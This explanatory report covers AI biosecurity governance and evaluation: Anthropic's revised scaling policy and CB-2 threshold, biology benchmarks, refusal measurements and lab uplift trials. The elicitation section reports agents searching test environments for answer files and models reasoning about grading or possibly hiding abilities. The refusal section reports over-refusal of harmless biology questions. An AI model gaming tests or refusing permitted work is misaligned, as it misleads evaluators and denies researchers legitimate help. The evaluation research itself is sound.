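Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic dropped that language in Version 3.0, published on 24 February. In the new version, it separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and promised regular Risk Reports on the overall danger from its models.

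For a model at CB-1, the change made little practical difference. Anthropic still promises unilaterally to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but it has had trouble keeping that promise. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports on an 11-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026.

The difference between Anthropic's unilateral commitments and its industry-wide recommendations matters much more at CB-2. On its own, Anthropic promises to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon, and share policy recommendations with governments. Its stricter industry-wide recommendation is that a developer make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to misuse the model reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights.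 Anthropic says this would probably require security close to RAND's Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop theft by state hackers, but it does not promise to reach that level alone. The unilateral plan is therefore weakest against state weapons programmes, which could do more with a stolen CB-2 model than almost anyone else.

The policy keeps some commitments to delay a model, but they depend on what competitors are doing and apply only to models that cross a separate threshold, for automating AI research. Crossing CB-2 alone does not trigger them. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances.

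The main reason Anthropic gives for the rewrite is a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also admits that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, and uses biology as the example. Its models now pass most of the biological tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

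In its original plan, Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this ambiguity left it with what it called "a weak external case" for action. The American government had meanwhile shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, also explain the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold. Such a declaration could have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work. If the company had held back for that reason, the public could have been falsely reassured.

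Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first. They still think it makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely, because breaking a promise to pause would have drawn more public criticism than reporting that the risk is high. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own frameworks and use Anthropic as an excuse. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. The old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones, and the policy's second version broadened this escape clause. They prefer an honest account of Anthropic's limits to a promise it probably would not keep.

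Their preference is reasonable, but it depends on the Risk Reports being informative enough for readers to tell a close decision from an easy one. Everyone would have seen a pause, whereas Anthropic writes the reports, decides what to redact, and must commission an outside review only in narrow circumstances.

### The moving threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has described its upper biological threshold in three ways in little more than a year. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. By version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the threshold covered help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Version 3.3, effective 26 May 2026, introduced the current test of whether a model can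 stand in for a world-leading specialist.

Anthropic (2026) says in its list of policy updates that it made the last change "to better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas reports that the company considers it a clarification, not a substantive change.

There is a good case for the new wording, because "help" is a poor measure of danger for experts, who routinely get help from journals, software and colleagues. If the real obstacle to a novel weapon is a shortage of a few hundred people, the important question is whether a model removes that shortage. Anthropic also now specifies the kind of team, the number of specialists and the baseline year. SaferAI researchers criticised frameworks for leaving such details undefined.

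The case against the new wording rests on the timing and direction of the change. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 two days after the new wording took effect. In the system card for its next major model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

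That last finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that the rewording was only a clarification. A model that significantly helps well-resourced actors is at or very near a threshold defined as significant help to an expert-backed team, but it could remain below one defined as replacing the specialist. The new wording therefore appears to set a higher threshold in this respect, whatever Anthropic intended. The comparison is not exact, because the sentence about Mythos 5 does not specify that the help was with novel weapons of pandemic severity.

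None of this shows that Anthropic moved the threshold to let Mythos 5 pass. The company also did not treat the judgement as a reason to loosen its safeguards. It launched Fable 5, the same model with stricter safeguards, with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and that several states probably have active weapons programmes that a frontier model could speed up.

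Anthropic extended its safeguards without declaring that the model had crossed the threshold. This is better than waiting for a clear result, but it means the threshold no longer determines when safeguards change, which was its purpose under the if-then logic. For an outsider, the blocked questions are better evidence than the CB-2 decision of when Anthropic became seriously worried about expert misuse.

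### A worked example: Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The public version, Fable 5.2, again uses the same underlying model with tighter restrictions, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. The company had to decide whether the model could replace a rare specialist, and it based that decision partly on an exercise in which teams used the model on demanding research problems. The two scenarios concerned bacteriophages and rare-earth elements, so the exercise measured research ability without asking anyone to design a weapon. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results.

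Some of the results suggest that Mythos 5.2 does replace expertise. Expert graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, was 8.4 working days. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same of the rare-earth scenario.

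Other results suggest limits to the model's abilities. Graders also scored the reports on feasibility, and no report from any model so far has scored above 3 out of 10. The best-rated report came from a team of bacteriophage experts, which suggests that human expertise still mattered. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and treated small variations on existing work as new ideas. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but bad at judging what was novel or which technical details were important.

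On this evidence, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. The reasoning fits the threshold's current wording. A world-leading specialist is valuable largely for judging which plausible plans will fail. Mythos 5.2 lacked that judgement, which a model does not need in order to save someone three weeks of reading.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. Graders estimated the time savings, and participants guessed how they would have done without the model. The teams also reported serious problems with the product and its tools, which the model may not have caused. A determined group with better software might get more out of the same model, so the exercise could understate the model's capabilities.

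Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects that outsiders cannot tell what result would have changed it. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic does not say whether either a feasibility score of 5 or a result of 30 working days would have been enough. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Mowshowitz had made a similar complaint earlier in 2026 in *Claude Opus 4.6*, which supported the release of that model but argued that Anthropic's process for such decisions "is breaking down".

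A related difficulty is that Anthropic often judges a new model by comparing it with the last one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reasons that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. It had made that earlier judgement "with some uncertainty". This method works well if the first judgement was right and someone occasionally checks a model against the threshold itself. Otherwise, a series of modest improvements could take a model past the threshold without any single improvement seeming large enough to prompt action.

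MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that the CB-2 decision depends heavily on labor-intensive tests. The most recent new automated test for CB-2 that it knew of was an RNA design task from May 2026. Anthropic released several stronger models in the following six months, and exercises with expert teams are hard to repeat properly at that speed.

### Where the leading models stand

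As of the end of 2026, Anthropic treats its leading models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) summarises OpenAI's and Google's ratings as of mid-2026. OpenAI continued to treat GPT-5.5 as High in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical capability level, although Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold. It applied precautionary safeguards to both models. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

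These ratings do not show that Gemini was safer than its rivals. Google's critical level is defined by added harm on a severe scale, while OpenAI's High is defined by meaningful help to a novice, so the same model could fall below the first and above the second. OpenAI and Anthropic also moved models into the higher category when they could not rule out the relevant capability, whereas Google has an intermediate stage for that situation. A Gemini model at the alert threshold may therefore have similar capabilities to a GPT model at High.

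OpenAI has already applied its highest capability label on uncertain evidence in cybersecurity. In 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its next frontier model, whereas earlier models had reached only High. A similar announcement in biology would have effects well before any release, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development.

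## Testing a model's biological knowledge and skills

Companies test what a model can do to decide whether it has reached a threshold. Many of these tests involve only the model and a grader. The cheapest are question sets that software can mark in minutes, while the most demanding require the model to operate scientific software on its own for hours. Companies usually combine several kinds of test. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic used automated tests, questioning by experts and two trials with human participants to assess Claude Mythos Preview.

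### Question sets

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy is a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that a weapons maker would need. It excludes anything its authors considered too sensitive to publish. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests ordinary research skills such as interpreting a figure or understanding a protocol. Question sets like these are cheap enough to run on every version of a model. But a model can answer many questions about published biology and still be unable to explain why an experiment failed.

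SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure that more practical kind of knowledge. The original version has 322 questions, each of which describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Virologists wrote the questions, and other virologists reviewed them. According to TakeoverBench's score-tracking page, *Biological weapons development*, the test covers knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work and is hard to find through a web search. It focuses on methods with dual-use potential and leaves out openly hazardous material.

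Each question in the current version of the test offers between four and ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for picking every true one and no false one. Guessing therefore earns almost nothing, and even specialists do badly. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* cites a baseline average of 22.1% for virologists who answered questions in their own fields and could use the internet.

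All-or-nothing marking also magnifies small differences, so scoring more than twice as high as the virologists does not mean that a model has twice their knowledge of virology. If a question has six statements and someone judges each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, they will get the whole question right about 23% of the time. With 90% accuracy on each statement, they will get it right about 53% of the time.

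Models overtook the virologists quickly. Cai's *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (2025) reported that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, matched the median virologist. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 48% later that year. In April 2026 SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. In June GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Progress on this test has slowed to about ten points in the 14 months after o3.

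Open-weight models now do well on four related SecureBio tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), released in November with the company's first open-weight model, compared 13 such models.

| Test | Subject | Expert reference score | GPT-5.5, pre-release, April 2026 | Best open-weight model, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 22.1% | 52.0% | 56.4% (text-only questions, revised version) |
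| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory methods | 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with pathogens of particular concern | 31% | 64.7% | 61% |
| World-Class Biology | Knowledge that only a handful of specialists have | 14% | 53.2% | 47.9% |

The two VCT scores are not strictly comparable because SecureBio revised the test in July 2026 and Reflection AI used only the 107 questions without images, on which experts scored 21.1%. Even so, anyone can now download a model that scores higher than the typical expert on each of these tests. Companies that keep their weights private have a clear lead only on World-Class Biology, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%.

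### Long answers and questioning by biologists

Multiple-choice questions include the right answer, but a real user has to rely on whatever the model writes. Some tests therefore require a long answer, such as a plan or an explanation, and score it against a rubric. For World-Class Biology, experts list what a good answer must contain and which errors it must avoid. OpenAI has used long-form questions on biological risk that it developed with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. SecureBio has written long-form virology tasks.

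Having experts mark every answer is slow, so testers increasingly have other AI models mark answers against a rubric. Reflection AI used a jury of three models and took the majority verdict. AI marking makes long-form tests almost as cheap as multiple choice, but testers then have to check the marking. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, concluded that they needed to study their automated grader more rigorously before judging how well it worked. They also struggled to write rubrics that properly handled the order of steps.

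Outsiders often lack the details they need to judge such a test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three company reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. The report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 criteria for any one test, even counting those it met only in part. The report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23.

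In expert red-teaming, biologists question the model directly. They can follow up a vague answer, notice a subtle mistake or change direction when the model's answers show more knowledge than expected, which a fixed set of questions does not allow. Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, with OpenAI's external filters switched off.

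The scientists found that the model usually discussed dangerous topics in general terms and withheld practical detail. They thought this probably limited its usefulness to a novice, but that an experienced person might still benefit from its advice on where a project was likely to get stuck. They also saw it plan experiments, an ability that no multiple-choice test would have revealed. When one of them described a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched those in the unpublished study that had followed.

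Red-teaming depends on a few people's judgement, which is its weakness. MCNAIR noted that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the exercises behind Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Another team might have asked different questions, and nobody can rerun a conversation on the next model and compare the scores. Red-teaming is most useful for finding abilities and faults that nobody had thought to test for.

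### Agents that use biological software

An agent is a model that can take actions as well as answer questions. It runs code, searches the web and uses other programs, often for hours. Agents matter for biosecurity because many biological models are hard to use. Someone has to choose the right tool, prepare the data, get the software running and interpret the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an agent could do this work for both novices and experts.

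SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* introduced a test of this kind, ABC-Bench. Its three tasks involve planning how to build a DNA sequence from shorter pieces, the screening of DNA orders, and writing code for a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 and other frontier models have beaten the median expert. But the tasks require programming as well as biology, so a good biologist who writes poor code will score badly. The comparison therefore measures the ability to finish the task on a computer more than it measures understanding of the biology.

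The most detailed public study of agents and biological tools comes from RAND. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether an agent could pick the right tool and then operate it for a hypothetical user with some background in the life sciences but no experience with specialised software. The study covered seven models: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and three Chinese open-weight models.

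For the first part, they wrote 61 questions and asked each one both with and without a list of 53 tools to choose from. In 32 of the questions, they described only a function, such as predicting a protein's structure. Six of the seven models scored above 80% on these when they could choose from the list. In the other 29, they described a project with some potential for harm, and most scores fell to between 30% and 70%. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The researchers caution that the two sets contain different questions, so the second set may simply be harder.

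For the second part, they gave agents the code for two tools and asked them to do a basic operation with each. One tool predicts how mutations affect a virus's ability to escape antibodies, and the agents had to reproduce calculations from its published paper. The other designs proteins, and the agents had to produce a variant of the protein they were given, which was either a harmless fluorescent protein or one from a virus. Each agent had ten attempts at every version of a task.

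Agents that did not refuse could generally do the work, though rarely every time. They tended to understand what the software was for but make one small mistake, such as overlooking gaps in a data file. Lee and colleagues think a careful user, even one new to the software, could have caught many of these mistakes. OpenAI had reported much weaker results for earlier models. On a task with the protein-structure tool AlphaFold, a specially trained GPT-4o succeeded 10% of the time and o1 never did.

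The researchers also varied how much biology they put into the instructions, to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. More information helped only sometimes, which they had not expected, and with the viral protein the agents did worse as the instructions grew more detailed. Expertise in biology may therefore help less in directing an agent than one would assume.

These results don't show that an agent can design a dangerous protein. Lee and colleagues scored whether agents used the software sensibly, but they made none of the designs in a laboratory and did not check whether any would work. Most designs from such tools fail, and a real project would have to filter and test many of them. The study also provides little evidence of what GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 can do with viral proteins, because those two models refused most of the viral tasks or were blocked by their developers'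 filters. The open-weight models rarely refused and did about as well as the proprietary ones on the harmless protein, although that task was too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

### Whether a model will answer

A model's dangerous biological knowledge matters less if the model reliably withholds it. BioTIER, a benchmark that Marshall and colleagues at SecureBio published in July 2026, measures whether models do so. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt passed three rounds of review.

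The prompts fall into three sets. The 249 in "Catastrophe Avoidance" concern the narrow range of knowledge most relevant to a mass-casualty attack, which the researchers want models to withhold from general users. The 149 in "Biomedical DURC" (dual-use research of concern) cover methods that could be misused but that many scientists need. The researchers recommend that models refuse these prompts from the public but answer them for verified researchers. The 144 in "Related Biology" are harmless, although some are close to sensitive subjects, and a model should always answer them. Most earlier tests of refusal did not separate catastrophic from ordinary dual-use questions, so a developer could not tell whether its model was refusing to help with a weapon or with legitimate research.

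Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models. On the two sets of questions that a model should refuse, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The highest rate among open-weight models was 47.1%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, and its unnecessary refusals clustered around subjects close to the boundary of what a model should refuse. Such caution hinders people who work on biosecurity. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes using AI agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity tests, getting refusals from nearly every model, and finishing the work by hand.

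The results also go out of date quickly. When the researchers repeated the test on four models in July, weeks after the first run, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. Only Claude Opus 4.8's rate had stayed the same. Developers can change filters without releasing a new model, so a pre-release score may not describe the product people are using a month later.

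BioTIER does not measure whether an answer is right. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts, but some of its answers may have been wrong or too vague to use. To estimate how much a model could help an attacker, testers need both its refusal rate and its scores on tests of knowledge and skill.

### When a low score misleads

Elicitation means getting a model to do its best on a test. A bad prompt can prevent this, but so can other faults, even trivial ones. In Reflection AI's tests, some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer instructions, and the scoring software would have treated their answers as missing if the company had not corrected for it.

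Refusals distort scores more. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, yet it outscored GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered. If testers count refusals as wrong answers, they underestimate what a knowledgeable model knows, and if they exclude refusals, they compare models on different questions. The best solution is to test a version that has not learned to refuse. SecureBio had such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it set a new record on the ABC-Bench task about screening DNA orders. The version meant for launch refused the task outright. With only that version, testers could have measured how well the refusals worked, but not what an attacker would gain by getting past them.

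A model's test results can also depend on how much time and money it is given. MCNAIR examined an RNA design task in which Anthropic allowed Mythos 5.1 two hours and a million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), worth about $50 at the public price. People doing the same task had two to three hours, at wages that MCNAIR put at $150 to $250 an hour. MCNAIR estimated that the people received two to ten times the model's resources, and worried that the model could have done better with more.

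A model's score can also depend on how repeated attempts are counted. On the same ABC-Bench screening task, Reflection AI's Beam averaged 27.9% over all its attempts, but 51.6% when the company counted only the best of three for each problem. The average is the right measure of a product's reliability, but the best attempt may be more relevant to misuse if the user can recognise it.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. It could refuse more often than it would with a real user, or hide an ability. A September update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that reason about how they will be graded, and warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes. Both documents discuss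 the problem in connection with alignment rather than biology.

Biological tests have provided a little direct evidence that models notice when they are being tested, which they would have to do to hide an ability. Reflection AI read the records of its agents' work and found that several had speculated about the grading criteria. Beam and another open-weight model, Inkling 1T, had searched the test environment for files that might contain the expected answers. They found nothing useful, and models that never looked did equally well. These agents were trying to raise their scores, so the searches are not evidence that models hide what they know about biology.

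### What changes when models beat the experts

A well-run test can rule out danger more easily than establish it. Helping a novice make a pathogen requires many abilities, including explaining methods, adapting them and working out why something failed. If a model clearly cannot troubleshoot a virology experiment, it cannot give the novice all the help they need, so the company has a good argument that the risk is low. A model that passes the test has shown only one of the necessary abilities.

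For several years, developers could cite models' poor scores on biology question sets as evidence that the models lacked dangerous capabilities. Models now outscore experts on most of these sets, so companies can no longer "rule out" such capabilities and have come to depend on red-teaming and trials with people.

A test is saturated when nearly every model passes it, because it no longer separates strong models from stronger ones. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looks for questions that still do, using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. Many tasks were uninformative, but a set of hard ones still distinguished between models. Recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers think are relevant to real risks. A flat average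 on an old benchmark could therefore hide improvement on the tasks that matter most for risk.

Developers have responded with tests that leave more room for higher scores. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three that OpenAI reported in November. For Bio-Probe, seven academics supplied 21 experimental results they had not yet made public, so the model could not have learned the answers from published papers. The model had to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a hypothesis. In EUREKA-Bench, the model invents methods for computational biology, and graders score each method's accuracy and novelty separately. The third test, by Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory project a model can carry out alone, using harmless organisms.

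These tests come closer to measuring the judgement that separates a specialist from a well-read student. They are also small and new, and OpenAI calls the first two exploratory. Bio-Probe covers only 21 results, so a few lucky predictions could noticeably change a model's score.

### From a score to a risk

The main criticism of all these tests is that nobody knows how to convert a score into a probability of harm. Epoch AI made this criticism after examining the biological tests of eight AI companies. It found that the public benchmarks the companies relied on had saturated rapidly, and that even those designed around practical laboratory skill left out much of the complexity of real work. Turner's review, which draws on hundreds of papers, focuses on the same gap between what the tests measure and real-world risk. SecureBio largely agrees about its own tests, and its *2025 in Review* calls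 the relation between benchmark scores and real-world risk "an open question".

The gap between test results and real-world risk has several causes. A test gives the model a clear problem that experts have already solved, but a novice may not know which question to ask or may misdescribe what happened in the laboratory. Testers also score the model's answer, not what a user does with it. An attack also requires a person with the intention, money and patience to carry it out, and a test of the model doesn't measure these.

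Developers mostly defend the tests as early warnings. On this view, a high score is reason enough for a company to prepare safeguards or run a more expensive study, even if it does not prove that the model is dangerous. Google DeepMind's alert threshold formally works this way. Marshall and colleagues also argue that studies with human participants are slow, costly and ethically constrained, so they cannot replace tests that a company can run on every model.

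The defence is convincing for the period when models were catching up with experts, and it fits the precautionary safeguards of 2025. It is less convincing now because every leading model triggers the warning, so a company cannot use it to decide which models need stronger safeguards than their predecessors.

Similar scores can also lead to opposite decisions. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the VCT, and OpenAI treated it as High in biology. Beam scored 52% on the text-only questions of the revised VCT, and Reflection AI rated its biological risk "Limited" and released the weights. The models are not equally capable, since GPT-5.5 did much better on World-Class Biology, but the companies also used different baselines. For its threshold, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, whereas Reflection AI asked whether Beam added anything to the open-weight models people could already download.

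## Experiments on whether AI helps people do biology

A model can outscore virologists on a written test and still be of little use to someone who does not know what to ask it. To measure uplift (how much a model helps people) directly, researchers give some participants a model, withhold it from others, and compare how well the two groups do the same task. Companies have run several such trials in which participants write plans. Laboratory trials are much rarer. In the only large one, AI models from mid-2025 made no clear difference to whether novices could finish the work.

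### What a good trial needs

The control group needs internet access. Otherwise, researchers would count information that people could have found with a search engine as a benefit of the AI model. Researchers must also keep the control group from using AI, including the summaries that search engines now show above their results.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more motivated or more skilled than people who do not. It evens out such differences on average, but one group can still end up more skilled by chance, especially if the groups are small.

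Nobody can ethically ask novices to make a dangerous pathogen, so researchers choose a harmless task that needs similar skills. Any conclusion about real pathogens depends on how closely the two tasks resemble each other.

Graders should not know which participants had access to the model. A grader who knew that AI had helped with a written plan might be swayed by the plan's fluent prose or look harder for mistakes. Researchers can also register their main outcome in advance, so they cannot pick the most striking of many measurements afterwards.

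### Trials of written plans

The first two well-known trials came out in early 2024 and used models from 2023. At RAND, 12 teams spent 80 hours each planning a biological attack on paper, some with a model and some with only the internet. According to the online research report *Bioweapons*, plans made with and without a model did not differ significantly in viability. The average score was slightly lower with one of the two models and slightly higher with the other. The models were public versions whose refusals hindered the teams, so the trial partly measured the effect of safeguards. With 36 participants, only a very large effect would have been detectable.

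OpenAI ran an experiment with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, using a research version of GPT-4 with weaker guardrails. With the model, the experts' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students' scored 0.25 points higher, but neither gain was statistically significant. If the pattern was real, the experts benefited more, perhaps because they could tell good answers from bad ones.

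Anthropic's trials in 2025 produced larger effects. In March it reported that novices with its model wrote somewhat better plans than novices with only the internet, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. In the trial for Claude Opus 4 that May, the group with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as the control group. Anthropic based its decision to apply its ASL-3 safeguards partly on this result.

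Later trials used more skilled participants. Biologists with doctorates who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as a control group on a written virus-reconstruction task. In April 2026, experts using Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. That difference was statistically significant, though graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

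These multiples are hard to compare because the control group's score limits how large they can be. If the control group averages 25%, the model can at most quadruple the score, and at 50% it can only double it. A smaller multiple among experts may therefore reflect a higher-scoring control group rather than a less helpful model. Still, a multiple measured against a control group is more informative than the estimated time savings from Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2.

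### Trials in the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to get bacteria to produce a test peptide. Some could use the internet and OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, while the rest could use only the internet. The AI group did slightly better, but with only ten people the difference could easily be due to chance.

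The large trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The research nonprofit Active Site, then called Panoplia Laboratories, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues describe the design and results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

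An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to an AI group and 76 to an internet group. The AI group could use the internet and any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet group and let its members read online forums but not post questions. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received a goal for each task and a list of supplies, some irrelevant, but no instructions.

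After a warm-up in measuring liquids, participants could attempt three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. These represent the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. An extra task involved measuring RNA. Two coordinators who took no part in the scoring collected the samples under code names, and the team mixed the two groups' samples before anyone assessed them.

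| Task | AI group | Internet group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group succeeded at all three core tasks, which was the outcome registered in advance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The difference closest to significance was in keeping cells alive, which the AI group also achieved about six days sooner.

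Other results also suggested modest help. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them the completion rate was higher in the AI group. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group kept cells alive, compared with 62.5% of the other group, a statistically significant difference. This comparison is weaker evidence because people who keep coming to a laboratory for eight weeks are no longer a random selection.

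### How much uplift the trial could rule out

There may be a real difference even when an experiment finds "no significant difference". The confidence interval is more informative because it shows the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well.

The success rates were 4 ÷ 77, or 5.2%, and 5 ÷ 76, or 6.6%, so the AI group did 1.4 percentage points worse. To allow for chance, take each group's success rate, multiply it by its failure rate and divide by the number of people. Then add the two results and take the square root:

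√(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.038

The standard error is 3.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference, so it runs from about −8.8 to +6.1 points. This formula is rough when only nine people succeed. Newcombe's method, which is built from Wilson intervals and better suited to small counts, gives about −10 to +7 points.

The trial therefore rules out the effect it was designed to find. The researchers had planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, a difference of almost 22 points. The ten-point rise in the Centre for the Governance of AI's scenario is also above the interval, but the trial does not refute that scenario, because it concerns graduates and a more difficult virus.

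A smaller effect is still possible and might matter. A rise of five percentage points is well inside the interval and would nearly double the internet group's success rate. Among a thousand similar novices, about 66 would succeed without AI, and an effect at the top of the interval would add another 60 or 70.

The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI reducing the chance of success by about three quarters, and also with AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

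The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more precise result. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it is the best available estimate of how much the 2025 models helped.

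### What held the novices back

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, surveyed 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was a success rate of 12% with the internet and 27% with AI. The virologists' median predictions, 30% and 40%, were the furthest from the actual results, although the sample was too small to show that virologists in general are worse at predicting this. Their practical experience does not seem to have made them sceptical about what novices could do.

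One familiar explanation is that biology depends on hands-on skill. Participants' opinions fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show good technique. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

But the models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how SecureBio and RAND researchers reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The researchers concentrated on DNA assembly, where participants had to choose the right pieces and method before starting the physical work. A model could in principle make those choices entirely on a computer.

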